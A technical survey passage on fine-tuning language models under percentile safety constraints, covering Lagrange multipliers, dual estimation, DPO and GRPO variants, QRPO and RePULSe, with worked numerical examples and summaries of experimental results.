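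In practice, the problem is a pass rate that is very small rather than zero. If one response in a million passes, reaching a 95% pass rate with r₀ = 0 requires λ ≈ 16.8β and a divergence of about 12.9 nats, compared with 0.094 nats when starting from 80%. The constraint is strictly feasible, but the tilt would have to raise the probability of each passing response by a factor of nearly a million.

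Strong duality holds for distributions, but not necessarily for the models that a network can represent. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* treats the same problem with the network's weights as the variables. When the maximum in D is taken over the weights, the minimum of D is still an upper bound, but it may be strictly higher than what any weights can achieve under the constraints. The paper finds that the size of this gap depends on how closely the network can approximate the ideal distributions.

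### Two thresholds on one reward

Suppose 10% of the reference model's responses to a prompt score below a threshold t₁, 40% score between t₁ and a higher threshold t₂, and 50% score at least t₂. The developer wants 98% of responses to reach t₁ and 70% to reach t₂. If both requirements hold exactly, the three bands contain 2%, 28% and 70% of responses, so their probabilities are multiplied by 0.2, 0.7 and 1.4.

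With r₀ = 0 and β = 1, the weighted reward is 0 in the bottom band, λ₁ in the middle band and λ₁ + λ₂ in the top band. The ratio between the factors of neighbouring bands gives each multiplier:

- λ₁ = log(0.7/0.2) = log 3.5 ≈ 1.25
- λ₂ = log(1.4/0.7) = log 2 ≈ 0.69

The KL divergence is 0.02 log 0.2 + 0.28 log 0.7 + 0.7 log 1.4 ≈ 0.103 nats.

Both multipliers are positive because meeting either requirement alone would not meet the other. Enforcing only the requirement at t₂ would scale both lower bands by 0.6 and leave 6% of responses below t₁. Enforcing only the requirement at t₁ would raise the top band to only about 54%. If the developer instead wanted 94% of responses to reach t₁, λ₁ would be zero, even though only 90% of the reference model's responses reach it, because the requirement at t₂ would already move enough probability out of the bottom band. Comparing the reference model's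 pass rates with the requirements one at a time is therefore not enough to tell which constraints will need a positive multiplier.

Huang and colleagues show that the multipliers are unique unless some weighted combination of the constrained scores depends on the prompt alone. With two thresholds, this happens when no response scores between them, because the two indicators are then identical. If the required pass rates are also identical, D determines only the sum λ₁ + λ₂. The best policy is unaffected because it depends on the multipliers only through this sum.

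### One multiplier for many prompts

A population-level constraint has the same multiplier on every prompt. If r₀ = 0, the tilt therefore multiplies the odds of passing by e^(λ/β) on every prompt. Suppose the reference model passes 90% of the time on the easy half of the prompts and 50% on the hard half, and the developer requires an average of 90%. The factor has to be about 4.66, which raises the pass rate to 97.7% on the easy prompts and 82.3% on the hard ones.

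If the constraint applies to each prompt separately, the problem splits into one one-dimensional problem per prompt. In the example with β = 1, the easy prompts already meet the requirement and have a multiplier of 0, while the hard ones need a multiplier of log 9 ≈ 2.20. The average KL divergence rises from 0.14 to 0.18 nats. The developer also needs a separate multiplier for every prompt.

### Estimating the multipliers from samples

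No one can compute Z_λ(x) exactly, so Huang and colleagues sample K responses per prompt from the reference model, score them once and save the scores. They estimate D by replacing the average inside the logarithm with the sample average. For the gradient, they weight each saved response by exp((r₀ + Σ λ_i 1_i)/β) and scale the weights to sum to 1 for each prompt. The estimated pass rate on a prompt is the total weight of its passing responses.

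The estimated D is also convex, and minimising it involves only m numbers and a table of scores. The developer can reuse the table when β, the thresholds or the required pass rates change.

In the example with a pass rate of 80%, the number of passing responses in a sample of 100 has a standard deviation of 4, and the resulting error in λ has a standard deviation of about 0.25. If λ is too low by this amount, the tilt gives a pass rate of 93.7% instead of 95%. If λ is too high by this amount, the pass rate is 96.1%. These random errors partly cancel out over many prompts.

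A small K also causes a systematic error that adding more prompts does not remove. Suppose the reference model passes 10% of the time on every prompt, with r₀ = 0 and β = 1, and the developer requires 95%. The correct multiplier is log 171 ≈ 5.14. With K = 10, about 35% of prompts have no passing response in their sample. The estimated pass rate on these prompts is zero at every λ, so the estimated average can't exceed about 65%, and the requirement wrongly appears infeasible. With K = 30, only 4.2% of prompts have no passing response, but the estimated pass rate on the other prompts must then average more than 95% to meet the requirement. Even with an unlimited number of prompts, the estimated multiplier would be about 7.3. Using it would give a true pass rate of 99.4% and a divergence of 2.25 nats, when 1.99 nats would be enough to reach 95%.

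Huang and colleagues observed a similar effect with their constraint on the average safety score. They used up to 1,000 prompts, with up to 128 responses per prompt from a version of Alpaca-7B. For fairly large safety margins, the estimated multiplier stabilized once they used around 600 prompts. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the estimate tended to be too large, most clearly when the margin was large. They conclude that the number of responses per prompt deserves more attention than the number of prompts. This should matter even more for an indicator reward, since a sample with no passing responses doesn't show how rare they are.

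A large λ/β worsens the problem by concentrating the weight on the passing responses. At λ = 5.14 and β = 1, a passing response has 171 times the weight of a failing one. In a typical sample of 30 responses with three passes, those three have 95% of the weight. If r₀ also varies, the factor exp(r₀/β) can put most of the weight on just one of them, which then largely determines the estimate for that prompt.

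Chittepu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the estimated multiplier. The part that comes from sampling K responses per prompt shrinks in proportion to 1/√K but grows exponentially with the ranges of the reward and the weighted cost, divided by β. These quantities do make estimation harder, but the bound is too loose for choosing K. For one indicator constraint with r₀ = 0, β = 1 and a search over multipliers up to 2, this part of the bound falls below 0.01 only with about 24 billion responses per prompt. In the example with a pass rate of 80%, 10,000 responses already reduce the standard deviation of the estimated multiplier to 0.025.

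The same paper tests estimated multipliers on a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with about 3 billion parameters. The models' weights stay fixed, and best-of-n sampling returns the response with the highest reward minus λ times the cost. For both models, the average cost exceeded its limit when λ was below the estimate and met the limit when λ was above it. The estimates were therefore about right for this procedure, although best-of-n sampling only approximates the tilt.

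An estimated multiplier can also carry over to new prompts. Latham and Moharrami used about 74,000 training prompts with two candidate responses each, so they could compute the tilt exactly, without sampling. They maximised a learned safety score while requiring an average helpfulness score of at least −0.6473, up from −0.8867 under the reference distribution. The policy they found scored −0.6479 on the training prompts, just short of the requirement, and −0.6287 on about 7,000 test prompts. With only two candidates per prompt, however, the experiment avoids the problem of rare passing responses.

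To allow for uncertainty in the multiplier λ, Chittepu and colleagues suggest re-estimating it on random resamples of the calibration prompts and using a high percentile of the results. This guards against an unlucky choice of prompts. It does not correct the error from having too few responses per prompt, since every resample reuses the same responses. When that error already makes λ too large, using a high percentile makes λ even larger.

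## Training a model on the weighted reward

Minimising the dual function gives the best policy π_λ as an explicit reweighting of the reference model. The developer still has to train a network to produce responses with roughly those probabilities. Since π_λ is also the optimum of ordinary KL-penalised training on the reward r₀ + Σ λ_i 1_i, the developer can use the usual fine-tuning methods with this weighted reward in place of the original one.

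Most published methods limit an average cost, E[c] ≤ τ, and train on r − λc. A percentile requirement fits this form if c is the indicator 1{r < t} and τ = α. The reward r − λ1{r < t} differs from r + λ1{r ≥ t} only by the constant λ, so both have the same optimum. Some papers instead require an improvement over the reference model, which here is a difference in pass rates, such as 0.15 for a model that must go from 80% to 95%. The formulas need no other change, but the indicator affects which data are useful and removes the main advantage of some methods.

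### Policy-gradient methods

PPO and GRPO need prompts and a scoring function. The current model generates responses, the reward models score them, and each update raises the probability of responses that score above a baseline and lowers the probability of the others. To train on the weighted reward, the developer adds λ_i to the score of every response that reaches threshold t_i.

In the earlier example, 80% of the reference model's responses pass, the developer requires 95%, and λ ≈ 1.56 with r₀ = 0 and β = 1. The average score at the start is 1.25. A passing response is 0.31 above this baseline and a failing one is 1.25 below it, so each failure has four times the effect of a pass. As the pass rate rises, the KL penalty offsets more of these differences, until it cancels them at 95%.

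Safe RLHF, by Dai and colleagues, runs PPO on r − λc and changes λ during training. For a percentile requirement, the update would be

λ ← max(0, λ + η(f − α)),

where f is the share of failing responses in the latest batch and η is a step size. This needs no saved responses from the reference model, and λ adjusts to what the network actually does. However, f is noisy. With 256 responses and a true failure rate of 5%, its standard deviation is about 1.4 percentage points. The multiplier also keeps rising while the model is still catching up with earlier increases, so it can overshoot and then oscillate. Huang and colleagues warn that such simultaneous updates may never converge. In PPO, each change of λ also makes the network that predicts the expected reward out of date. Fixing λ in advance avoids the last two problems, but then nothing corrects a wrong value of λ.

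GRPO's baseline is the average score of a prompt's group of responses. In its original form, GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which interferes with the multiplier. If r₀ = 0, every score is either λ or 0, so dividing cancels λ, and a multiplier of 0.1 produces the same update as one of 10. If r₀ varies, dividing has the same effect as multiplying β by the standard deviation, because GRPO applies the KL penalty separately from the standardised score. The effective β then differs between prompts, so a multiplier calculated for the original β is wrong. Subtracting the average without dividing avoids both problems. Even then, a group in which every response passes provides no information about the constraint, and at a pass rate of 95% this happens in about two thirds of groups of eight.

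### Fixing the multipliers and training once

The two-stage approach comes from Huang and colleagues, who calculate the multipliers first and then train the model a single time. Their first algorithm, MoCAN, requires a reward model and a safety model. It takes pairs of responses to the same prompt, either sampled for the purpose or from an existing dataset, and gives each pair a new label. The label is random, and the probability that y₁ wins is

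σ(r_λ(x, y₁) − r_λ(x, y₀)),

where r_λ is the weighted reward. Ordinary DPO on these labels then has π_λ as its optimum, provided that there are enough pairs and the network is flexible enough.

The randomness is necessary because, if the higher-scoring response always won, the labels would record the order of the two scores but not the distance between them. With r₀ = 0 and an indicator reward, every positive λ would produce the same dataset, and DPO would push the pass rate towards 100% regardless of the requirement.

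Random labels can be very noisy, though. In the one-prompt example with β = 0.1, λ is about 0.156, so a passing response beats a failing one only 54% of the time, and DPO must estimate λ from this slight preference. Reducing the standard error to 0.025 takes about 6,400 pairs with one pass and one failure, and an error of that size still shifts the pass rate by more than a percentage point. If the model passes 80% of the time, only 32% of its pairs are mixed, so the developer needs about 20,000 pairs in total. The developer can remove the label noise without changing the expected loss by including both orderings of each pair and weighting them by their probabilities, which are 0.54 and 0.46 for the mixed pairs here.

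A graded cost shows which response is safer in nearly every pair, whereas an indicator does so only when the two responses fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Such pairs become scarce as failures become rare. Pairs on the same side are still useful because they teach the model to let r₀ determine the relative probabilities of their responses.

Huang and colleagues' second algorithm, PeCAN, replaces the two scoring models with preference data. The developer trains one model with DPO on helpfulness comparisons and another on safety comparisons. Each model's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), serves as a score. These scores lack the prompt-specific term β log Z(x), but that term cancels because the constraint compares the average safety score with the reference model's average. The developer then calculates λ, relabels the pairs and trains a third model.

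PeCAN does not work for an indicator with an absolute threshold, because the missing terms do not cancel. It could still enforce a requirement on ranks, but it would need additional reference responses to locate each prompt's threshold.

The experiments used Alpaca-7B and the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, with about 27,000 training pairs and β = 0.1 for MoCAN. The researchers chose eight required changes in the average safety score, including a negative one that allowed a decline. For each requirement, they calculated a multiplier from saved responses and trained a model with it.

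| Multiplier λ | Predicted change in average safety score | Measured change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

The prediction falls within the interval in six cases, and in the other two the model improved more than predicted. This is a good match, especially since training changed only a small set of added weights (LoRA). For the three strictest requirements, however, the midpoint of the interval is 0.1 to 0.2 below the prediction, so these models probably fell slightly short. Such errors would matter more for a percentile requirement, because a model that passes 93% of the time instead of 95% fails 40% more often.

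These measurements came from the same cost model that supplied the training labels, so they reflect how well the fine-tuned model fitted that model's scores, not how safe a person would find its answers. GPT-4 Turbo also compared each method's responses with those of the original Alpaca model. At any given level of helpfulness, MoCAN was the safest of the methods tested, which included Safe RLHF and DPO on either kind of preference alone. PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN. The researchers attribute this partly to its log-ratio scores, which matched the frequencies of human preferences less closely than the reward and cost models did.

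Training each model took about 15 hours on one graphics card with 48 GB of memory. Huang and colleagues compare this with 20 hours per run for an earlier constrained method on a more powerful card.

### Multipliers for a network that cannot reach the optimum

The multipliers in MoCAN and PeCAN are correct if the policy can be any distribution, but a network with limited capacity cannot represent every distribution. Suppose that training cannot change the model's behaviour on 20% of prompts, and that the reference model passes 80% of the time on every prompt. With r₀ = 0, β = 1 and a requirement of 95%, the dual function again gives λ ≈ 1.56. Training with this value raises the pass rate to 95% on the prompts where behaviour can change and leaves it at 80% on the others, for an average of 92%. To reach 95% overall, the model has to pass 98.75% of the time where it can improve, which takes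 λ ≈ 2.98. The reference model's saved responses are not enough to calculate this larger value, because they contain no information about what the network can learn.

*Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* therefore proposes a method called CAID, which alternates between the two steps. The developer trains the model on the current weighted reward, measures how well the trained model meets the constraint, adjusts the multipliers and trains again. A one-shot run can provide the starting point. In the example, the first round would show a pass rate of 92%, and λ would rise until the measured rate reached 95%. An indicator is simple to measure. With 1,000 responses and a true pass rate of 95%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points.

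The dual function is convex even when the maximisation is over network weights, so adjusting the multipliers remains easy. However, the function can have kinks. At the best multiplier, a model with a pass rate of 90% and another with 99% might have the same Lagrangian value, while no model with a pass rate of 95% reaches that value. Choosing between the two models at random for each response would meet the requirement, but neither is the best single model that meets it. The paper proves that models which maximise the Lagrangian at nearly optimal multipliers come close to the best constrained policy, both in their objective and in meeting the constraints. How close they come depends on the same approximation error as the duality gap.

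This guarantee assumes that training finds the best weights for each weighted reward, which real training does only approximately. Experiments on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, the source of Huang and colleagues' preference pairs, showed significantly better constraint satisfaction and a better trade-off between objective and constraint. The method requires several rounds of training instead of one. A sensible compromise is to train once, measure the pass rate on new prompts, and continue only if the rate is below the target.

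### Primal-dual DPO

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, also update the multiplier between rounds, but they avoid training separate reward and cost models. The developer first trains a model π_r with ordinary DPO on helpfulness comparisons. For the reward r − λc, the best policy is then

π(y|x) ∝ π_r(y|x) exp(−λc(x, y)/β).

Solving for c expresses the difference in cost between two responses through their probabilities under π and π_r. Inserting this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss on safety comparisons, with y_s as the safer response and y_u as the less safe one:

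−log σ((β/λ)[log(π(y_s|x)/π_r(y_s|x)) − log(π(y_u|x)/π_r(y_u|x))]).

As written in the paper, this loss includes the original reference model, but that model cancels out. The result is ordinary DPO on safety data, with the helpful model as the reference and β/λ in place of β. A larger multiplier λ weakens the penalty for moving away from the helpful model. An earlier method, SACPO, also uses the relation between these two optimal policies, but it requires the developer to know the right multiplier in advance.

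Du and colleagues propose updating λ by asking several people whether each of the model's responses is unsafe. The algorithm applies the inverse of σ to the share of "unsafe" votes to estimate each response's cost, averages these estimates, and changes λ in proportion to the average. This requires many votes per response, because the inverse of σ is infinite when the vote is unanimous.

The paper proves that the loss in objective value and the violation of the cost limit shrink with more rounds, more votes and preference data that cover more of the possible responses. The guarantee applies to a model picked at random from all the rounds, so any particular model may violate the limit. The bound also grows with the number of possible prompts and responses. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens, so the bound has no practical value for a real language model.

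Most versions in the experiments used a fixed multiplier from 1 to 4 instead of updating it, so they penalised unsafe responses without enforcing a limit. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, the new models outperformed all the others when scored by Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, the new models with multipliers of 2 to 4 outperformed almost all the others, but Safe RLHF's final model was better. That model needs much more memory to train, whereas each fixed-multiplier version could be trained on one 96 GB graphics card.

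Further training of the λ = 2 model with a changing multiplier improved it significantly in under an hour on four GPUs. This version used an existing cost model instead of human votes, which loses part of the saving. The cost model came from the same project as the one used for evaluation, so the improvement may be partly specific to that kind of score.

Ordinary safety comparisons do not suit a percentile constraint. People can judge one of two unsafe responses to be worse, so training on their comparisons fits a graded cost and still penalises its average. The developer instead has to classify each response as passing or failing and derive the preference labels from that. If one response passes and the other fails, the passing response should win with probability σ(1), or about 73%. In any other pair, each response should win half the time. This gives up the method's main attraction, which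 was that it needed only comparisons. However, the preference labels do not depend on λ, so the same dataset can be used in every round, whereas MoCAN's pairs need new labels whenever λ changes. Updating λ also becomes easier, because one pass/fail classification per response is enough to estimate the failure rate.

### Applying the weighted reward at inference time

A developer can also leave the model's weights unchanged and use the weighted reward while the model generates its answer. Chittepu and colleagues call this Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA). After estimating λ from saved responses, the developer uses r − λc as the score in an existing decoding method. This can be best-of-n sampling, which scores complete responses, or a token-level method, which scores the unfinished text and adjusts the probability of each next token.

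Chittepu and colleagues report that LARA improved the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness for both kinds of decoding. Best-of-n performed best among the inference-time methods and came close to models fine-tuned directly on preferences. The researchers call the token-level version a heuristic because the exact probability of the next token depends on every possible continuation.

An indicator makes that calculation more manageable. If r₀ = 0 and v is the probability that the reference model will finish with a passing response after a given token, the tilt multiplies that token's probability by a factor proportional to

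1 + (e^(λ/β) − 1)v.

In the example with λ ≈ 1.56 and β = 1, a token that raises v from 0.8 to 0.9 becomes about 9% more likely relative to one that leaves v unchanged. The developer would need a model that predicts v from unfinished text. An ordinary reward model is a risky substitute because a harmless opening may lead to a harmful answer.

Applied to complete responses, best-of-n does not reproduce the required pass rate. If r₀ = 0, best-of-n with any positive λ selects a passing response whenever one is available, so best-of-two passes 96% of the time in the example, whether the developer asked for 85% or 95%. Rejection sampling reproduces the tilt exactly. It accepts every passing response and accepts a failing one with probability e^(−λ/β), here 21%; otherwise it resamples. The resulting pass rate is 95%, with an average of 1.19 attempts.

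However, discarding every failing response takes only 1.25 attempts on average and gives a 100% pass rate. A developer who can score every response before showing it therefore has little reason to let 5% of failures through. A percentile constraint is more useful for fine-tuning, where the reward model is available during training but would be too slow or expensive to run on every answer.

### Regression on percentile ranks

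Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), by Matrenok and colleagues, trains on individual responses instead of pairs. Its reward is a response's rank u among the reference model's responses to the same prompt, which makes the normaliser Z a known number for continuous rewards. The exponential tilt therefore gives a target for every response:

log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = u/β − log Z.

The loss is the squared difference between the two sides. With β = 0.1, the target is about 10u − 7.7, so a top-ranked response should become ten times as likely as before and a median response about one fifteenth as likely. A single scored response is enough here, and it can come from an existing dataset, whereas DPO needs pairs to cancel Z. The Swiss open models Apertus, released in 2025 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, were aligned with QRPO.

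QRPO maximises the average rank, so despite its name it doesn't constrain a quantile. A policy that gets rank 1 in 90% of cases and rank 0 in the rest averages 0.9, so it scores higher than a policy that always gets rank 0.85.

The same regression can nevertheless enforce a percentile requirement, as the following derivation shows. Let the threshold for each prompt be the reference model's own quantile at level q. By definition, a share q of the reference model's responses fail and a share 1 − q pass. If r₀ = 0, the normaliser is therefore the same on every prompt:

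Z = q + (1 − q)e^(λ/β).

The developer doesn't have to minimise the dual function either. The failure rate has to fall from q to α, so the probability of every failing response must change by the factor α/q and that of every passing response by (1 − α)/(1 − q). The regression targets are the logarithms of these two factors:

- log(α/q) for a failing response
- log((1 − α)/(1 − q)) for a passing response

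If 90% of responses must reach the reference model's 30th percentile, the target is log(1/3) ≈ −1.10 for responses that fall short and log(9/7) ≈ 0.25 for those that pass. Neither target depends on β. The corresponding multiplier is 1.35β, but training never uses it. Training can also use a failing response without pairing it with a passing one.

The developer can keep the average rank as the main reward as well. The normaliser is then

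Z = β[(e^(q/β) − 1) + e^(λ/β)(e^(1/β) − e^(q/β))].

With β = 1, maximising the average rank alone puts 79.6% of responses above the 30th percentile, and setting λ ≈ 0.83 raises this share to 90%. When β is below about 0.4, the share already exceeds 90% without a constraint. At QRPO's β = 0.1 from the earlier example, fewer than 0.1% of responses would fall below the threshold. A rank constraint therefore matters only when β is large or the requirement is much stricter.

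The main practical weakness is the estimate of each prompt's threshold. With 20 reference responses per prompt, the true share of responses below the estimated 30th percentile varies with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If the true share is 40%, matching every target would give the model's responses a total probability of about 90%. Probabilities must sum to 100%, so training can only approximate the targets. With 200 reference responses, the standard deviation falls to about 3 points.

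With an absolute threshold, the failure share q(x) differs between prompts, so the developer has to estimate it for each one. The normaliser q(x) + (1 − q(x))e^(λ/β) is still much easier to estimate than the normaliser for a raw reward, because it depends on a single proportion. In the example with a pass rate of 80% and λ ≈ 1.56, estimating log Z from 20 responses gives a standard error of about 0.08.

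## Learning from and measuring rare low-reward responses

A model learns to meet a percentile requirement mainly from the contrast between failing and passing responses, and failures become rarer as it improves. At a failure rate of 1%, a batch of 64 responses contains no failures about 53% of the time (0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53). All 64 indicator rewards then equal 1. If the baseline is the batch average, every reward equals the baseline, and the constraint has no effect on that update.

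GRPO runs into this problem sooner because its groups are small. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the probability that all G responses in a group receive the same mark as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the pass rate on that prompt. With groups of eight and a pass rate of 99%, this probability is 92%. Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% even for Big-Math, a set of about 216,000 maths problems of very mixed difficulty.

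These uninformative groups add noise but no bias, provided that training subtracts the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. With G responses per group, the average update is then the true gradient times (G − 1)/G, however rare failures are, and a higher learning rate can compensate for this factor. If training does divide by the standard deviation, rare failures also weaken the average update. Bay and Yearick calculate that, at a pass rate of 95%, groups of eight produce only 54% of the update that very large groups would produce, and that reaching 95% of that update takes 69 responses per group.

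The noise depends on the number of failures, not the number of responses. If 1% of responses fail, a batch of 64 contains 0.64 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.80. Reducing the standard deviation to 10% of the average takes about 100 failures, or about 10,000 responses.

When a batch contains no failures, only the main reward r₀ opposes the KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that the KL penalty dominated the updates during training on 190 maths problems that a small model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. Under a percentile constraint with r₀ = 0, the penalty would pull the model towards the reference model, and so towards a higher failure rate, until a failure appeared and the resulting update lowered the rate again. The two effects balance on average, but the pass rate fluctuates.

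According to *EP-GRPO* (2026), the DAPO algorithm discards groups with identical rewards and samples new ones. At a pass rate of 99%, a developer would have to generate about 13 groups of eight for each one kept. Discarding the rest also makes the constraint roughly 13 times as strong relative to the KL penalty, so the multiplier from the dual function would be far too large. The paper also describes another remedy, RL-ZVP, which derives a signal from the model's uncertainty about each token. This signal keeps training going but contains no information about which responses would fail.

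### Step-shaped and smoothed rewards

The step in the indicator reward is no obstacle to training, because the network's weights affect only the probabilities of the responses and the policy gradient never differentiates the reward. The pass rate on a prompt is the sum of π(y|x) × 1{r ≥ t} over all responses. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, its gradient is again an average over the model's own responses:

∇(pass rate) = E[(1{r ≥ t} − b) ∇log π(y|x)].

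The baseline b makes no difference on average, because probabilities sum to 1 and so the average of ∇log π is zero. The chance-constrained fine-tuning of Entesari and Fazlyab cannot use this formula, because its indicator depends directly on the weights.

A developer may still prefer a smooth reward, such as the sigmoid σ((r − t)/w), where the width w sets how gradual the transition is. With w = 0.5, a response 1 above the threshold t scores 0.88 and a response 3 above it scores 0.998, so the reward separates narrow passes from comfortable ones even when every response in a batch passes. This extra signal helps prevent failures only if they have the same cause as narrow passes.

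However, the average of the sigmoid is no longer the pass rate. If every response scores 0.5 above the threshold, the pass rate is 100%, but the sigmoid averages only 0.73. The average can also overestimate the pass rate, which is more dangerous. A response just below the threshold scores almost 0.5, so a model can average 0.95 while nearly 10% of its responses fail. To guarantee a 95% pass rate, the developer would have to require an average of 0.975. Reducing w shrinks the errors for responses away from the threshold, but it also shrinks the range of rewards over which the sigmoid provides extra signal. Convex duality still applies, because the smoothed score is a fixed function of the response, but it solves a different problem. The weighted reward then favours comfortable passes over narrow ones, whereas the indicator treats them equally.

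Evidence on whether smoothing helps is limited. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) compared two penalties on low rewards in preliminary tests with SmolLM-135M-Instruct, a model with 135 million parameters. A step penalty, which subtracts a constant from every reward below a threshold, performed similarly to an exponential penalty, which keeps growing as the reward falls.

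The step worked better with its threshold at −3 than at −5, even though the evaluation counted only rewards below −5 as failures. The paper prints these thresholds without their minus signs, which must be a slip. The researchers suspect that the model generalised from the milder failures to the worse ones. A stricter training threshold is an alternative to a sigmoid. If 10% of responses fail the stricter threshold, only about one in 850 batches of 64 contains no failure. With a stricter threshold, the developer has to measure the pass rate at the real threshold separately, because the multiplier no longer controls it.

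### Tilted quantile gradients

Li and colleagues differentiate the quantile of the cost instead. If F is the cumulative distribution of an episode's total cost and q is its quantile at level 1 − ε, which must be at most d, then F(q) = 1 − ε for every policy. Differentiating both sides with respect to the network's weights gives

∇q = −∇F(q)/f(q),

where f(q) is the probability density at the quantile. Since the method drops f(q), it follows −∇F(q), which is the gradient of the probability that the cost exceeds q. This amounts to training with an indicator penalty whose threshold is the current quantile. (Several of the printed formulas have the opposite sign and would penalise the low-cost episodes. That must be another slip, since the robots did learn to avoid collisions.)

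After each batch, the method moves its estimate of q part of the way towards that batch's quantile. Jiang and Hu (2023), in *Quantile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning using Two-Timescale Policy Gradient Algorithms*, had already updated a quantile and a policy at different speeds, but to maximise the quantile rather than constrain it.

The moving threshold keeps the share of penalised episodes close to ε throughout training, but a small ε still leaves few of them in each batch. At ε = 1%, a batch of 64 contains 0.64 penalised episodes on average, and its 99th percentile is practically its maximum.

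The tilt in the method's name refers to its updates of the multiplier λ, which changes by η(q − d) at each step. Early in training, q may be several times d, so λ rises quickly. Later it can fall by at most ηd per step, because costs cannot be negative. λ therefore overshoots, and the policy stays too cautious for a long time. To correct this, Li and colleagues vary the step size η according to how the estimated quantiles are distributed around the limit. While nearly all the estimates exceed the limit, the method shrinks increases in λ to about a tenth of their full size and leaves decreases unchanged.

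The same imbalance arises in language model fine-tuning when the multiplier λ changes by η(f − α), where f is the measured failure rate. With α = 1%, λ rises by 0.19η when f is 20% but falls by at most 0.01η when f is zero. A tilted step size could therefore help even developers who don't need quantile gradients.

The tests used three simulated tasks from Safety Gym, in which a robot moves towards goals and pays a cost of 1 at each step in which it collides with something. The limit was 15 per episode of 1,000 steps, and either 90% or 95% of episodes had to stay within it. One baseline, PPO-Lag, constrains the expected cost. The other, QCPO, approximates the quantile by adding a term to the expected cost, for which it assumes a particular cost distribution. PPO-Lag kept the average cost near 15, but fewer than 70% of its episodes met the limit. The two quantile methods compare as follows,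 with averages over five random seeds:

| Task | Required safe share | QCPO: return | QCPO: safe share | TQPO (tilted): return | TQPO (tilted): safe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEnv | 90% | 8.6 | 92% | 16.1 | 89% |
| SimpleEnv | 95% | 2.1 | 97% | 14.2 | 95% |
| DynamicEnv | 90% | 10.0 | 91% | 14.4 | 90% |
| DynamicEnv | 95% | 3.5 | 97% | 12.5 | 94% |
| GremlinEnv | 90% | 0.33 | 92% | 0.77 | 90% |
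| GremlinEnv | 95% | −1.43 | 94% | −0.66 | 93% |

The tilted method earned a higher return in all six cases. The paper says the method fully meets the safety requirements, but in three cases it fell one or two percentage points short, with a standard deviation of about one point between seeds.

Much of the gain came from the tilt. Without it, the method's return at the 95% level was 10.3 in SimpleEnv and 5.3 in DynamicEnv. Adding the tilt to QCPO raised its returns to 4.7 and 8.0, so in DynamicEnv QCPO's older approximation with a tilt did better than the quantile gradient without one. A tilt with fixed step sizes gave almost the full return, but only 92% of episodes were safe.

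The paper also proves that the method converges to the optimum. The proof requires the quantile estimate to adapt fastest and the multiplier slowest. It also assumes that the objective is strictly concave in the policy's parameters, which is not true of neural networks. The failures in these tasks were fairly common, at 5% or 10%, so the results are little evidence of how the method would perform on a language model that fails once in a thousand responses.

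### A learned proposal for low-reward responses

Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model samples it, so as bad responses become rare, the remaining ones receive hardly any updates. Zhao and colleagues address this by training a second model to produce the responses that the first should avoid.

Their method, RePULSe, starts from a target distribution that favours low rewards:

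target(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) e^(−k r(x, y)).

The factor π keeps the focus on failures that the current model might actually produce, and k sets how strongly the target favours the worst ones. Sampling from the target exactly is infeasible, so the researchers train a proposal model to approximate it. They chose a training loss that penalises the proposal for missing any part of the target, because they wanted it to find many kinds of failure. Each training step then has three parts:

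1. The proposal writes several responses to a prompt. The method weights each one by the ratio of its target probability to its proposal probability, and updates the proposal.
2. The policy writes its own responses and learns from their rewards in the usual way.
3. The policy also lowers the log-probability of the proposal's weighted responses, with a coefficient c that sets the strength of this effect.

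In a toy experiment, the researchers trained DistilGPT2, a small model, to complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so that they could calculate the exact probability of producing a word from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary methods reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. With RePULSe, the probability kept falling and ended much lower, at nearly the same average reward.

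The larger experiments used SmolLM-135M-Instruct with responses of up to 20 tokens and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with responses of up to 100. Some of the 20,000 training prompts were ordinary, and others were designed to provoke bad answers. A response counted as bad if its reward was below −5 for the smaller model (rewards ranged from about −7 to 7) or below −7 for the larger one (about −10 to 10). The baselines were PPO, REINFORCE (a simpler policy-gradient method), REINFORCE with an extra penalty on low rewards, and a version of RePULSe that uses the policy itself as the proposal. All methods received the same total number of samples. RePULSe's proposal needs its own samples, so RePULSe made half as many policy updates.

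In both settings, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average return (reward minus the KL penalty) and the probability of bad responses, particularly where that probability was low. RePULSe did worse without a learned proposal. It also appeared to reduce the success of an automated attack that appends an optimised string to the prompt, although this test used only ten prompts.

The paper reports failure rates only in plots, but another measure shows how rare the failures were. As a check, the researchers measured the average return of the worst 0.01% of responses for the smaller model and the worst 0.3% for the larger one. They chose these percentages to match the reward thresholds. They evaluated 50,000 responses per training run for the smaller model, so its worst 0.01% consists of five responses.

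RePULSe's advantage depended on training long enough. With a weaker KL penalty, which makes training take longer to converge, it fell far behind baselines that had received twice as many updates. The researchers also expect the proposal model to learn less easily when the original model already fails very rarely, which is when a developer would need it most. A capable proposal model would also be dangerous if it leaked, because its purpose is to generate harmful text.

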